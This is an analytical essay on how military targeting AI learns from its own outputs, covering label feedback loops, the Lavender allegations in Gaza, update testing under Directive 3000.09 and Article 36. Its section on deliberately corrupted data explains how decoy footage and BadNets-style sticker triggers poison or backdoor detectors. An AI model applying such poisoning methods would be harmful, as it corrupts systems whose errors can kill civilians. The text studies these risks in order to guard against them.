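*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses one such loop in PredPol, software that forecasts where crimes will occur so that US police can patrol there. Officers record the crimes they discover on patrol, and those records influence where the software sends the next patrols. The paper uses a mathematical model and simulations to show that patrols can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates.

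The same arithmetic applies to drones. Suppose two districts contain equally many enemy vehicles, and half of all flights over either district find something. By chance, the records contain 60 past finds from the first district and 40 from the second. A unit chooses a rule for dividing its 10 daily flights between the districts.

| Rule for the 10 daily flights | Daily finds | Records after 20 days | First district's share of records |
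|---|---|---|---|
| All go to the district with more records | 5 and 0 | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| Split in proportion to the records | 3 and 2 | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| Split in proportion to finds per flight | 2.5 and 2.5 | 110 and 90 | 55% |

Sending every flight to the first district turns a small accidental difference into a ratio of four to one. The unit could not detect the mistake from the new records, which would still show 160 and 40 even if nine in ten flights over the second district would have found a vehicle. It would also have little reason to suspect a mistake, since its drones find five vehicles a day.

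When flights follow the records, the false difference stays the same on average. Each day adds three finds to one district and two to the other, which keeps the split at 60/40. But if there is a small true difference, the split widens. In the model that Ensign and colleagues used, a neighbourhood with a slightly higher crime rate eventually attracts nearly all patrols.

Dividing finds by flights removes the error, because both districts then show a rate of 50% and each gets five flights. Ensign and colleagues propose a similar correction for policing that gives less weight to discoveries in places that police visit often. But calculating the rates requires recent flights over both districts. If the unit reserves one flight a day to audit the second district, after 20 days it will have about ten finds from 20 flights. That gives a rate of 50%, plus or minus roughly 22 percentage points. The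 audit can show that the district isn't empty, but it can't detect a small difference between the two districts' rates.

The correction also requires comparable flights. If air defences force drones to fly higher over the second district, the drones will find fewer of the vehicles there, and the district will look emptier than it is even after the correction. No armed force has published the flight and detection records that would show whether its drones follow this pattern. The runaway effect is therefore inferred from research on policing, which is itself based on theory and simulation.

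### Approvals used as labels

Suppose a decision-support system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Reviewers reject five of the wrong ones and approve everything else, partly because people tend to accept a machine's advice. The log then contains 95 approvals and five rejections, so the system appears to be 95% correct when it is actually 90% correct.

If engineers retrain on this log, the model learns to avoid errors like the five that reviewers rejected, but the five they approved enter the training data as correct answers. The model therefore gets better at avoiding mistakes that reviewers can see, while the others remain or become more common. If the next version makes two visible errors and eight invisible ones, it is still 90% correct, but reviewers reject only two recommendations and the log records 98% as correct. A commander who relies on the log would conclude that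 retraining had cut the error rate by more than half.

The log doesn't show how often the system is wrong or how many of its errors reviewers miss, because the rejection rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. A rejection rate of 5% could mean that the system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch every error, or that it is wrong half the time and they catch one error in ten.

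An audit can separate the two. A second team draws 200 approved recommendations at random and examines the raw intelligence without seeing the first team's reasoning. If five of every 95 approvals are wrong, the team should find 10 or 11 errors, though chance could produce anything from about 4 to 17. At an hour each, the checks would take one analyst five weeks. By then crews may have struck many of the targets, so the audit protects people on later lists more than those on the list it checks. It also fails if both teams depend on the same misleading source. For example, two analysts who hear the same intercepted call may both mistake a cousin for the man they are looking for.

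### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed public allegations about errors in a targeting model concern Israel's Lavender system. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham (2024), in an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account, reports that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and that its training data included data on civil defence workers.

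Civil defence workers in Gaza are rescuers and firefighters. If the people who prepared the training data labelled some of them as Hamas operatives, the model would have learned to treat a rescuer's pattern of calls and contacts as suspicious and raised other rescuers' scores. The training procedure would have worked as intended, but on mislabelled data.

According to Ynet, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that it was 90% accurate, and the military then approved its extensive use. Because the sample was random, the figure is more informative than a log of approvals would be. But the check measured agreement with Israeli intelligence's definition of a Hamas operative. If that definition covered some civil defence workers, the checkers could have counted them as correct. The figure also applies only to the threshold in use when the sample was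 taken. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target, and a lower threshold would have brought in more people on weaker evidence. If the implied 10% error rate did apply to the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 men were wrongly listed as Hamas operatives.

In Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The military reportedly didn't require officers to examine the raw intelligence. Checking a target's sex catches women whom the system marked by mistake, but not a male rescuer, a policeman or a man with the same name as a militant. If anyone later used these approvals as training labels, the labels would have added almost no information to the model's own output.

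Strike results would not have corrected the labels either. Abraham reports that, to save time, the military dropped its usual damage assessments after strikes on junior militants marked by AI, and that officers didn't know whether a strike had killed the intended man, let alone how many civilians had died with him. This is the strongest reported example of missing assessments in a targeting system, although it rests on anonymous testimony.

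The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement that The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) printed in full, it said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike, and it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a later statement, which Ynet quotes in an article on a Washington Post investigation, it said its tools had reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

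The directive and the officers' accounts of review may both be accurate, since the officers may not have followed the directive. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool was first used in Gaza in 2021 and rated people by their suspected association with militant groups. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. Calling a system a database doesn't rule out a model, since a database can store the scores a model computes.

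According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the presentation used positive-unlabelled learning. Its training data contain some people whom analysts have labelled as militants and many others without a label, most of whom are civilians and some of whom are militants whom nobody has identified. The model can estimate how likely someone with certain features is to be on the labelled list. If analysts have identified the same share c of militants whatever their features, then

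chance of being on the list = c × chance of being a militant

Engineers can therefore divide a person's chance of being on the list by c, the share of militants who are on it, to get the person's chance of being a militant. If c is 40%, a 20% chance of being on the list means a 50% chance of being a militant.

This method gives wrong scores when intelligence officers watch some people more closely than others. In an invented example, analysts have identified 60% of militants in one neighbourhood and 20% in another, and two men, one from each, both have a 50% chance of being militants. Their chances of being on the list are 30% and 10%. Dividing both by the average identification rate of 40% gives scores of 75% and 25%. The first man's score is three times the second's because officers watched his neighbourhood more closely. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how, or whether, it corrects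 for this. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses the same kind of learning, but much less is public about that system.

None of this establishes a feedback loop in the strict sense. The closest evidence comes from the same Unit 8200 officer's talk at Tel Aviv University. According to the Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, the officer, whom it calls Yoav, said his team started from known groups, calculated each person's close circle and relevant features, ranked the results, set thresholds, and used "intelligence officers’ feedback to improve the algorithm". He said that the new methods helped produce 200 targets during the ten days of fighting in May 2021, and that the unit updated its systems 150 times in that period.

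No public source shows that Israel retrained Lavender or the Gospel on approvals or strike results in the war that began in October 2023. Officers' feedback on the algorithm's results sounds like labelling followed by retraining, but "improve" could also mean adjusting a threshold or adding a feature by hand. The 150 updates, about 15 a day, are even weaker evidence. Yoav mentioned them while explaining how unusual cases in wartime strained the platforms, so many were probably software repairs. Lavender's flawed labels have been reported, but their return through later rounds of training is an inference. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

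An audit inside the military would need people who can recognise mistakes in the source material. The Washington Post found that 60% of Unit 8200's staff worked in engineering and technology by October 2023, twice the share of a decade earlier, at the expense of roles such as Arabic-language experts. A unit with more engineers can retrain a model more often, but with fewer language experts it is less likely to notice that a suspicious message was a joke.

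### Deliberately corrupted data

An enemy can also corrupt the data on purpose. Computer scientists call this data poisoning when the aim is to change what a model learns. Decoys meant only to deceive can easily have the same effect. In the earlier example, a detector reported 45 of 50 inflatable tanks as real. Suppose crews strike 20 of those 45, analysts record 20 destroyed tanks, and engineers add the footage to the training data along with footage of 80 real tanks. A fifth of the new "tank" examples then show inflatable decoys, and retraining makes the detector more likely to report such decoys as real tanks.

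If an analyst notices instead that the targets deflated without burning, the same 20 recordings can be labelled as decoys and used to train a better detector. Independent damage assessment therefore protects against deception as well as honest mistakes, provided it happens before the footage is used for training.

Armed forces have long fooled each other's sensors, and Barrett-Taylor and Wilde note that the enemy on the ground easily spoofed American sensors in the jungles of Laos during the Vietnam War. The spoofing gave the system false inputs but didn't corrupt its training, since the computers of the time didn't retrain a model on the results. The best demonstrations of poisoned training come from civilian research. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that someone who controls the training of a road-sign classifier can make it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever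 the stop sign carries a certain sticker. The classifier performed well on signs without the sticker, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the flaw, and some of the effect survived retraining for another task. No confirmed case of an enemy corrupting a targeting model in this way appears to be public.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that as armed forces mix secret intelligence with commercial and open sources, the added data make their decision-support systems more useful but also more exposed to forgery. An enemy would have to break into a classified archive to change a recording, but anyone can post a forged photograph or publish a false shipping document, and AI makes forgeries easy to produce in bulk. The article also warns that a military that only wants to fool a targeting system may cause civilian deaths or escalation by corrupting data that others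 use.

The standard defence is provenance, a record of where each item came from, who labelled it and what has happened to it since. If a source turns out to be false, staff can use the record to find everything it supplied. Provenance is easiest to establish for footage from a force's own drones and hardest for clips from social media. Provenance records also don't expose decoys, because a recording's history can be completely accurate even if the crew filmed an inflatable decoy.

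### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which relays CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had AI write up this conclusion as an intelligence report, which went out across the military.

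Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or an internal government system, and Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN didn't specify the real cargo or the destination, but Homeland Security News Wire reported that the supposed components were going to Iran.

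The error was probably a plain misreading, since nobody has reported that an enemy planted false data. It was not a data feedback loop either, because the chatbot processed text the analyst supplied, and there is no reported sign that anyone retrained it on the result. The model's error entered the records in a finished report that readers had no obvious reason to distrust. Another analyst might then have cited the report as a separate source, or engineers might have added it to the training examples for a future model. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

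If the report had opened with a provenance note explaining that a chatbot had identified the cargo from a manifest and intercepted signals, every reader would have known what to check. The officials who stopped the operation did eventually check, but aircraft were already on the way. Officials may not have time to check when a target is about to disappear.

Records need a date as well as a source. More than 150 people died when a US missile hit an elementary school in Iran in 2026. Air Force Times reports that sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that didn't show the school. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for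 deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame people rather than AI. Their explanation fits the other reports, because outdated information can mislead planners whether or not they use an AI model. Human Rights Watch examined data on Gaza that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake, and found population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. The data resembled those that the military reportedly used to monitor evacuations and plan operations.

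Correcting a wrong record in the database doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. Engineers have to identify which versions used the record, go back to one from before the mistake, and retrain without it. If nobody kept the older version or a list of its training data, they may have to start from scratch, while units in the field either keep using the faulty detector or do without one.

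## How far the loop is automated and how new versions are checked

Automating the loop can get a corrected detector to units sooner, because software retrains and installs a model faster than people could. It can also send every unit a worse detector before anyone has checked it. The risk depends on which steps still require a person and which checks a new version must pass before release.

### Automated learning and autonomous weapons

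An automated feedback loop is different from an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the targets an operator has selected. Both definitions concern the attack itself, so neither depends on whether anyone retrains the software.

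Take a drone whose pilot steers it by hand and chooses every target. When it lands, software could upload the video, label it, retrain a detector overnight and install the new version by morning. A person would control every shot, but nobody would control what the detector learned. A naval mine that explodes when it senses a ship's magnetic field is the reverse. Nobody picks its target, and it can lie on the seabed for ten years without learning anything. (Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to mines at all.)

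According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the directive's definitions have spread into wider debates, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Even if a person were guaranteed to approve every strike, that would not settle who approves changes to the software that advises that person.

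### What software and people do in each link

Systems record data mostly automatically wherever they have storage and connections. The Pentagon's War Data Platform, which collects military data for other software to use, was drawing on about 4,000 sources from more than 55 organisations by May 2026, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the platform took in dozens of new feeds in real time during the war on Iran. People still decide which systems to connect and who may see the data.

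Labelling can be automated too, but this can reinforce a detector's mistakes. A detector outputs a box and a class, the same form as a label, so software can copy its output straight into the training data. Suppose a detector gives a crane lorry a score of 0.90 for "launcher" and the software saves "launcher" as the label. The loss in the next round is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, and training reduces it by pushing the score still higher. A common compromise is to accept labels for high and low scores automatically and send the doubtful ones to people, which saves most of the work but lets confident mistakes like this one through. The US geospatial agency's $100 million a year for labelling suggests that people still do much of it, and in Ukraine officials still watch the videos behind each claimed hit.

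The retraining runs unattended once someone starts it. People choose the examples, decide when a new round is due and, in Maven's case in 2022, called the suppliers. Stuart Wagner, the US Navy's chief data and AI officer, lists system updates among five areas in which AI helps the service learn faster from data, according to FedTech's *Digital Transformation Teams Are a Core Part of the Marines' AI Strategy* (2026). He doesn't specify whether those updates include new weights. The Marine Corps is also placing small teams in its forces. Their AI lead, Captain Christopher Clark, wants Marines to write "potentially disposable code" for the mission at hand. Such code can change what a targeting cell sees without any retraining, and central testers may never see it.

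Software can test a new detector on thousands of stored images in minutes and count its errors. People decide which images belong in the test, how many errors are acceptable and whether units get the new version. These decisions take more work when an organisation adds models, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has done for Maven, according to GovCIO Media. Forty models updated monthly would produce 480 releases a year. If one person took five working days to review each release, the reviews would require about 11 full-time staff, and managers would be tempted to let the automatic test decide.

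In the last link of the loop, where the software is used, it finds and ranks targets, and people mostly still approve them. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes a US-led exercise in Morocco in May 2026. One officer, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero, estimated that a decision in the drill took three minutes with Maven and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire. Leonguerrero said that systems able to fire without human approval already exist, but wouldn't say whether any real operation had used them.

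No public source describes a targeting system in which all five links run without people. But the tasks left to people are often quick decisions, which an organisation under pressure can drop without building any new technology.

### Intelligence that no person has touched

The NGA already circulates some intelligence that no analyst has handled. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the agency uses AI so routinely that it created a standard disclosure that a product "has not been touched by human hands". Frank Whitworth, the agency's director, said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know this. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* quotes him calling the disclosure a "living, breathing template" for every piece of "machine-generated GEOINT" (intelligence derived from imagery and location data).

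The agency is adopting AI for speed. One of its officials, named only as Markham in ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, wants it to cut the time information takes to reach analysts from hours to minutes. The article also says algorithms interpret context less well than human analysts. Using AI to report how many vehicles are at a depot is probably reasonable, but a machine-made report that infers why they are there would need more checking.

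Making these products with a model doesn't retrain anything, but they enter the archive, and engineers may later use them as training examples. The disclosure identifies the unchecked products, so engineers can leave them out or have someone check them first. This works only while the disclosure stays attached. An analyst who copies a machine-made finding into an ordinary report removes the warning, much as happened with the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship. The disclosure also doesn't show how often such products are wrong.

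### Models for units with poor connections

A pilot programme in the Pacific aims to bring models to units that can't rely on a distant data centre. Bala Selvam became chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific in early 2025 and found that most military data systems were designed for excellent networks. The region's headquarters in Hawaii is 9,000 miles from the second-largest data centre. Data from special operators went to Tampa, and data from the other services to Washington, before troops could use it.

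Selvam began by asking what people needed to do. Defense One reports that he took away staff members' computers, listed their tasks on whiteboards, and returned each piece of software only when someone could explain what it was for. He then worked with Amazon's cloud division to plan small computing clusters that need less power and may be harder for an enemy to find. Each would serve a battalion, replacing larger clusters that cover a whole division. Commanders would specify which tasks in every job go to people and which go to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. For example, they might assign six of ten tasks to people and four to agents.

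The return route for data matters most for the feedback loop. Joshua Hobgood of Amazon said the designers wanted a system that could "continuously learn", with tools in the field sending data back to the cloud. His description doesn't make clear whether the data would retrain models or only refresh the information they process. It also assumes that units will stay connected up to the point of a conflict. If the connection then fails, each cluster keeps the weights from its last update while the enemy switches to wartime behaviour. The designers later realised that smaller models can keep working offline. However, those models can't benefit from what other units have recorded since the connection failed. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* says that models in the field are only as good as the data they can ingest.

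### What the January 2026 strategy orders

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that addresses almost every stage of the loop. His memo for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, gave every military department 30 days to deliver an updated catalogue of its data and how to access it. The chief digital and AI officer may order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An organisation that refuses must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth called data hoarding "a national security risk" in a speech that month.

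These orders address a real problem, but they don't fund labelling, and they make it easier for wrong records to spread along with correct ones.

The memo tells officials to arrange with suppliers for the latest AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion for future purchases. The deadline applies to models that companies sell to everyone, so it mostly means replacing one general-purpose model with another. Replacement is a bigger change than a round of retraining because the new model may share no weights with the old one. The 30 days also have to cover security approval, integration and any testing. Another passage, closer to the feedback loop, calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting their comments within days, and "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt".

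The strategy also links simulation to operations. One of its seven lead projects, Ender's Foundry, is supposed to speed up AI-enabled simulation, including "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". The memo doesn't define these terms. Presumably developers would try out software in simulated battles, and records from operations would make the simulations more realistic. This could expose a bad update before it reached a unit. But if engineers use the same records to train a detector and to build the simulator, both will lack the enemy's new camouflage, and the detector will pass without being tested against it.

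Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" officials must remove where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute. Hegseth asks for measurements of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions. The memo's public text sets no maximum error rate or minimum test for an updated model, though he issued a classified annex separately. He also writes that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend.

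### Directive 3000.09 and changes to a system

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 has a broad rule for retesting changed systems and a much narrower one for approving them again.

After a weapon's initial operational test, any change must undergo "appropriate" verification and testing to make sure that critical safety features haven't degraded. This requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it would apply to a retrained detector in a guided missile. Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible. The word "appropriate" is broad enough that an overnight run on stored images might satisfy the requirement.

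The military services must watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. A detector whose weights haven't changed since last year may therefore need retesting because of distribution shift, for instance after the enemy starts using nets. The Department of Defense also requires proof that AI software can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. The directive slows some updates, but under it, a weapon that nobody can update quickly also counts as unsafe.

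Certain autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before units receive them. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, enough that the original approval no longer covers it. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need.

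The directive covers only weapons, so it probably doesn't cover Maven, which helps people choose targets. The same weights could then require a retest when engineers load them into a missile, but not when they install them in the software an analyst uses to select the missile's target. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily check how officials handle such cases.

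The text is also due to change, because President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026 in a memorandum meant to speed up military use of AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a 90-day deadline and yearly reviews afterwards, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* likewise predicted a new version by early September. The Pentagon may since have replaced the 2023 wording.

Two other Pentagon rules are relevant to updates. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions before release. Developers must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The approval rule covers code that AI tools write, but retraining alters a model's weights, and it is uncertain whether new weights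 count as an AI-generated change.

The other rule covers systems that shoot down or disable drones. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release copied by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk and generally complete legal reviews within ten days. The services must also accept an earlier safety review of the same "system, configuration and use case" until a material change adds a risk. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate work, provided that whoever decides whether a change is material didn't also make it.

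### Article 36 and new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the services buy or modify autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

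The article doesn't define "new", prescribe a method or oblige states to publish the result. In its 2006 guide to such reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again after modifying it. The guide isn't binding and was written mainly with physical weapons in mind. A lawyer reviewing a new artillery shell can rely on its blast radius staying the same, but a review of a targeting model depends on measured error rates, such as how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and these may change from one version to the next.

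### When a retrained model counts as new

In the simplest case, engineers retrain a detector on the same kinds of vehicle and make it slightly more accurate. Few lawyers would call the result a new weapon, but it can make fewer errors overall and still make more in some places. Suppose the test contains 10,000 harmless objects, 9,000 in open country and 1,000 in villages. The old version raises false alarms on 2% of both groups, and the new version on 1% of the objects in open country and 6% of those in villages. Total false alarms fall from 200 to 150, although those in villages triple. A release gate based only on the total would let this version through. With only 100 village objects in the test, false alarms there would rise from two to six, which could easily be chance, so the test must also include enough objects from the places where errors would do the most harm.

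A second update adds a target class, which effectively makes the detector a new version even if few lines of code changed. The detector used to recognise tanks and now also recognises pickup trucks with machine guns. Unlike tanks, pickups are common civilian vehicles. If the new version mistakes 1% of the 5,000 civilian pickups in a district for armed ones, it produces 50 false targets of a kind the earlier legal review didn't have to consider. Adding the class also shifts weights that the detector uses for tanks, so testers have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

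The third case involves no retraining. A decision-support system scores people by their suspected links to an armed group, and officers lower the score at which it recommends someone. At the old threshold it lists 300 people, 30 of them wrongly. The lower threshold adds 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. The number of people wrongly listed therefore rises more than sevenfold, to 230 out of 800.

| Change | Retest under Directive 3000.09 | New senior approval, for autonomous weapons that need it | New review under Article 36 |
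|---|---|---|---|
| Small accuracy update | Yes, if the detector is part of a weapon | Probably not | Probably not, unless errors shift to other objects or places |
| Added target class | Yes, if the detector is part of a weapon | Yes, if the class falls outside the approved targets | Probably |
| Lower threshold for recommending people | Probably not, since the system isn't a weapon | Does not apply | Disputed |

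These are interpretations, since neither text mentions retraining. Lawyers disagree on whether software that only advises people is a "means or method of warfare". The lower threshold does the most harm in these examples but is subject to the weakest checks. A rule that applies only when the model changes will not cover it. Armed forces could instead ask whether an update changes what or whom the system can recommend, where it works, or how often and about whom it is wrong. For this purpose, the counter-drone memo's phrase "system, configuration and use case" is better than a version number because a threshold is part of the configuration.

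### Fewer testers and unfinished laws

The Pentagon's independent check on such judgements has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that some of its functions were redundant. Under Directive 3000.09 this office oversees the standards for testing changes after a weapon's initial test, and decides which changes in behaviour need extra tests. The military services still do most of the testing, but the office has about half as many people to object when a service tests an update too lightly, and the January strategy calls for more updates.

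Congress has moved slowly in the other direction. Both committee versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Pentagon to set up teams to manage, oversee and assess AI models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The act that Trump signed in December 2025 includes such a team, drawn from several offices, and gives it until mid-2027 to produce a common framework for assessing models. It also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The framework will do little for models that units update in 2026, and Congress won't learn from the waiver notices about changes that officials decided were too small to need approval.

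The bills for the following year go further. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate committee bill on autonomous weapons and military AI, and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither is certain to pass. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Senate bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests. The officers responsible for fielding such systems would then also judge whether they work. Hegseth announced plans for a similar command on 30 September 2026, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts.

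International talks are further from a binding rule. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The group's mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The conference can open negotiations, but states would still have to agree on a text and ratify it. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the five states that voted against it, and either can block an agreement in Geneva under the consensus rule.

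Even a successful treaty might not cover the feedback loop. The experts' working description applies to weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening. It does not include a model that is retrained every week and recommends targets to an officer.

### Fast updates and slow release gates

A stale model can also get the wrong people killed. Suppose a detector learned to flag lorries on a certain road because only the enemy drove there last winter. The front has since moved, and families now use the road to return home. The old version will keep recommending their vehicles as targets until it is replaced. If a release gate holds back a corrected version for a month, these families remain at risk for that month, and the delay won't appear in accident statistics. The Iranian school strike involved outdated information rather than a stale model, but it shows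 the same danger.

The military argument is similar. Hegseth's lesson from Ukraine was that a force needs a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Maven's failures in the first Ukrainian winter support his view, since no amount of further testing would have fixed them.

In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, argued that a hasty revision of Directive 3000.09 could endanger American troops and allies if it compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement. His office published his questions, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might provoke accidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases and overflight rights. That last risk is a good reason to be cautious about updates that the enemy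 can influence. If a force retrains within days on whatever its drones filmed, decoys and poisoned data can quickly corrupt its software.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the old version makes 30 wrong recommendations a day and a good update makes 15. Testing takes ten days and catches every faulty update, and a faulty one would make 200 wrong recommendations a day. Waiting for the test then costs 150 extra errors if the update is good. Releasing at once costs 1,700 extra errors if it is faulty and nobody notices until the test ends. With p as the chance of a faulty update, the two choices break even when

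1,700 × p = 150 × (1 − p)

which gives p of about 8%. If fewer than one update in twelve is faulty, immediate release causes fewer errors on average. If units would notice a fault within a day and go back to the old version, its cost falls to 170 and the break-even point rises to 47%.

There are no public figures for any targeting system on what share of updates are faulty or how long units take to notice the faults, so outsiders can't work out the right delay. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, even though a wrong recommendation can kill people if it leads to a strike but only wastes a minute if an analyst dismisses it.

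Forces can run a new version in the background on the same video as the old one, hide its results from operators, and have people examine the cases where the two disagree. They can also give it to one unit first and keep the old weights installed everywhere, so that they can switch back in minutes. Both methods need labels and spare computing power, which a battalion with a small cluster and a broken connection may not have. An update that only improves recognition of tanks in snow could reasonably pass these checks in a day or two. One that widens the set of people a system may recommend as targets should wait for a slower review, even in wartime, because the errors are harder to see and the people wrongly listed have no way to report them.

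## What companies control in the loop

A release gate works only if the armed force can obtain, test and reject a new version. But a company usually trains that version, often sends the engineers who install it, and may understand its failures better than the armed force does. Control over military AI can be divided into six powers, which different parties can hold at the same time. This makes control easier to judge than treating it as a single thing that either firms or governments have, as arguments about it tend to do.

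### Six powers over one detector

For the detector that examined the vehicle at the farm, the powers are:

1. Holding the data. Someone stores the footage, the labels and the logs of what operators did, and can let others in or keep them out.
2. Permission to train. A company may be free to look at footage while it repairs a fault, but not to use that footage as training examples.
3. Owning the weights. The owner can copy the trained detector, sell it, or hand it to another company to improve.
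4. Issuing or withholding updates. Someone decides whether there will be a next version and what it will be like.
5. Restricting use. A supplier can forbid certain uses in the contract or train the model to refuse them.
6. Inspecting the system. This means access to the training data, the test results and the record of what the model did in operations.

One of these powers may be of little use without another. If a force owns 5 million frames of video but its contractor owns the labels, the force would have to label every frame again to change contractors. If the force owns the weights but employs nobody who can retrain them, it can use the detector indefinitely, but the detector will miss more targets as the enemy changes.

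Ukraine divided the powers deliberately. Its defence ministry keeps the footage and grants permission to train, while companies leave with the weights.

### Palantir's place in Maven

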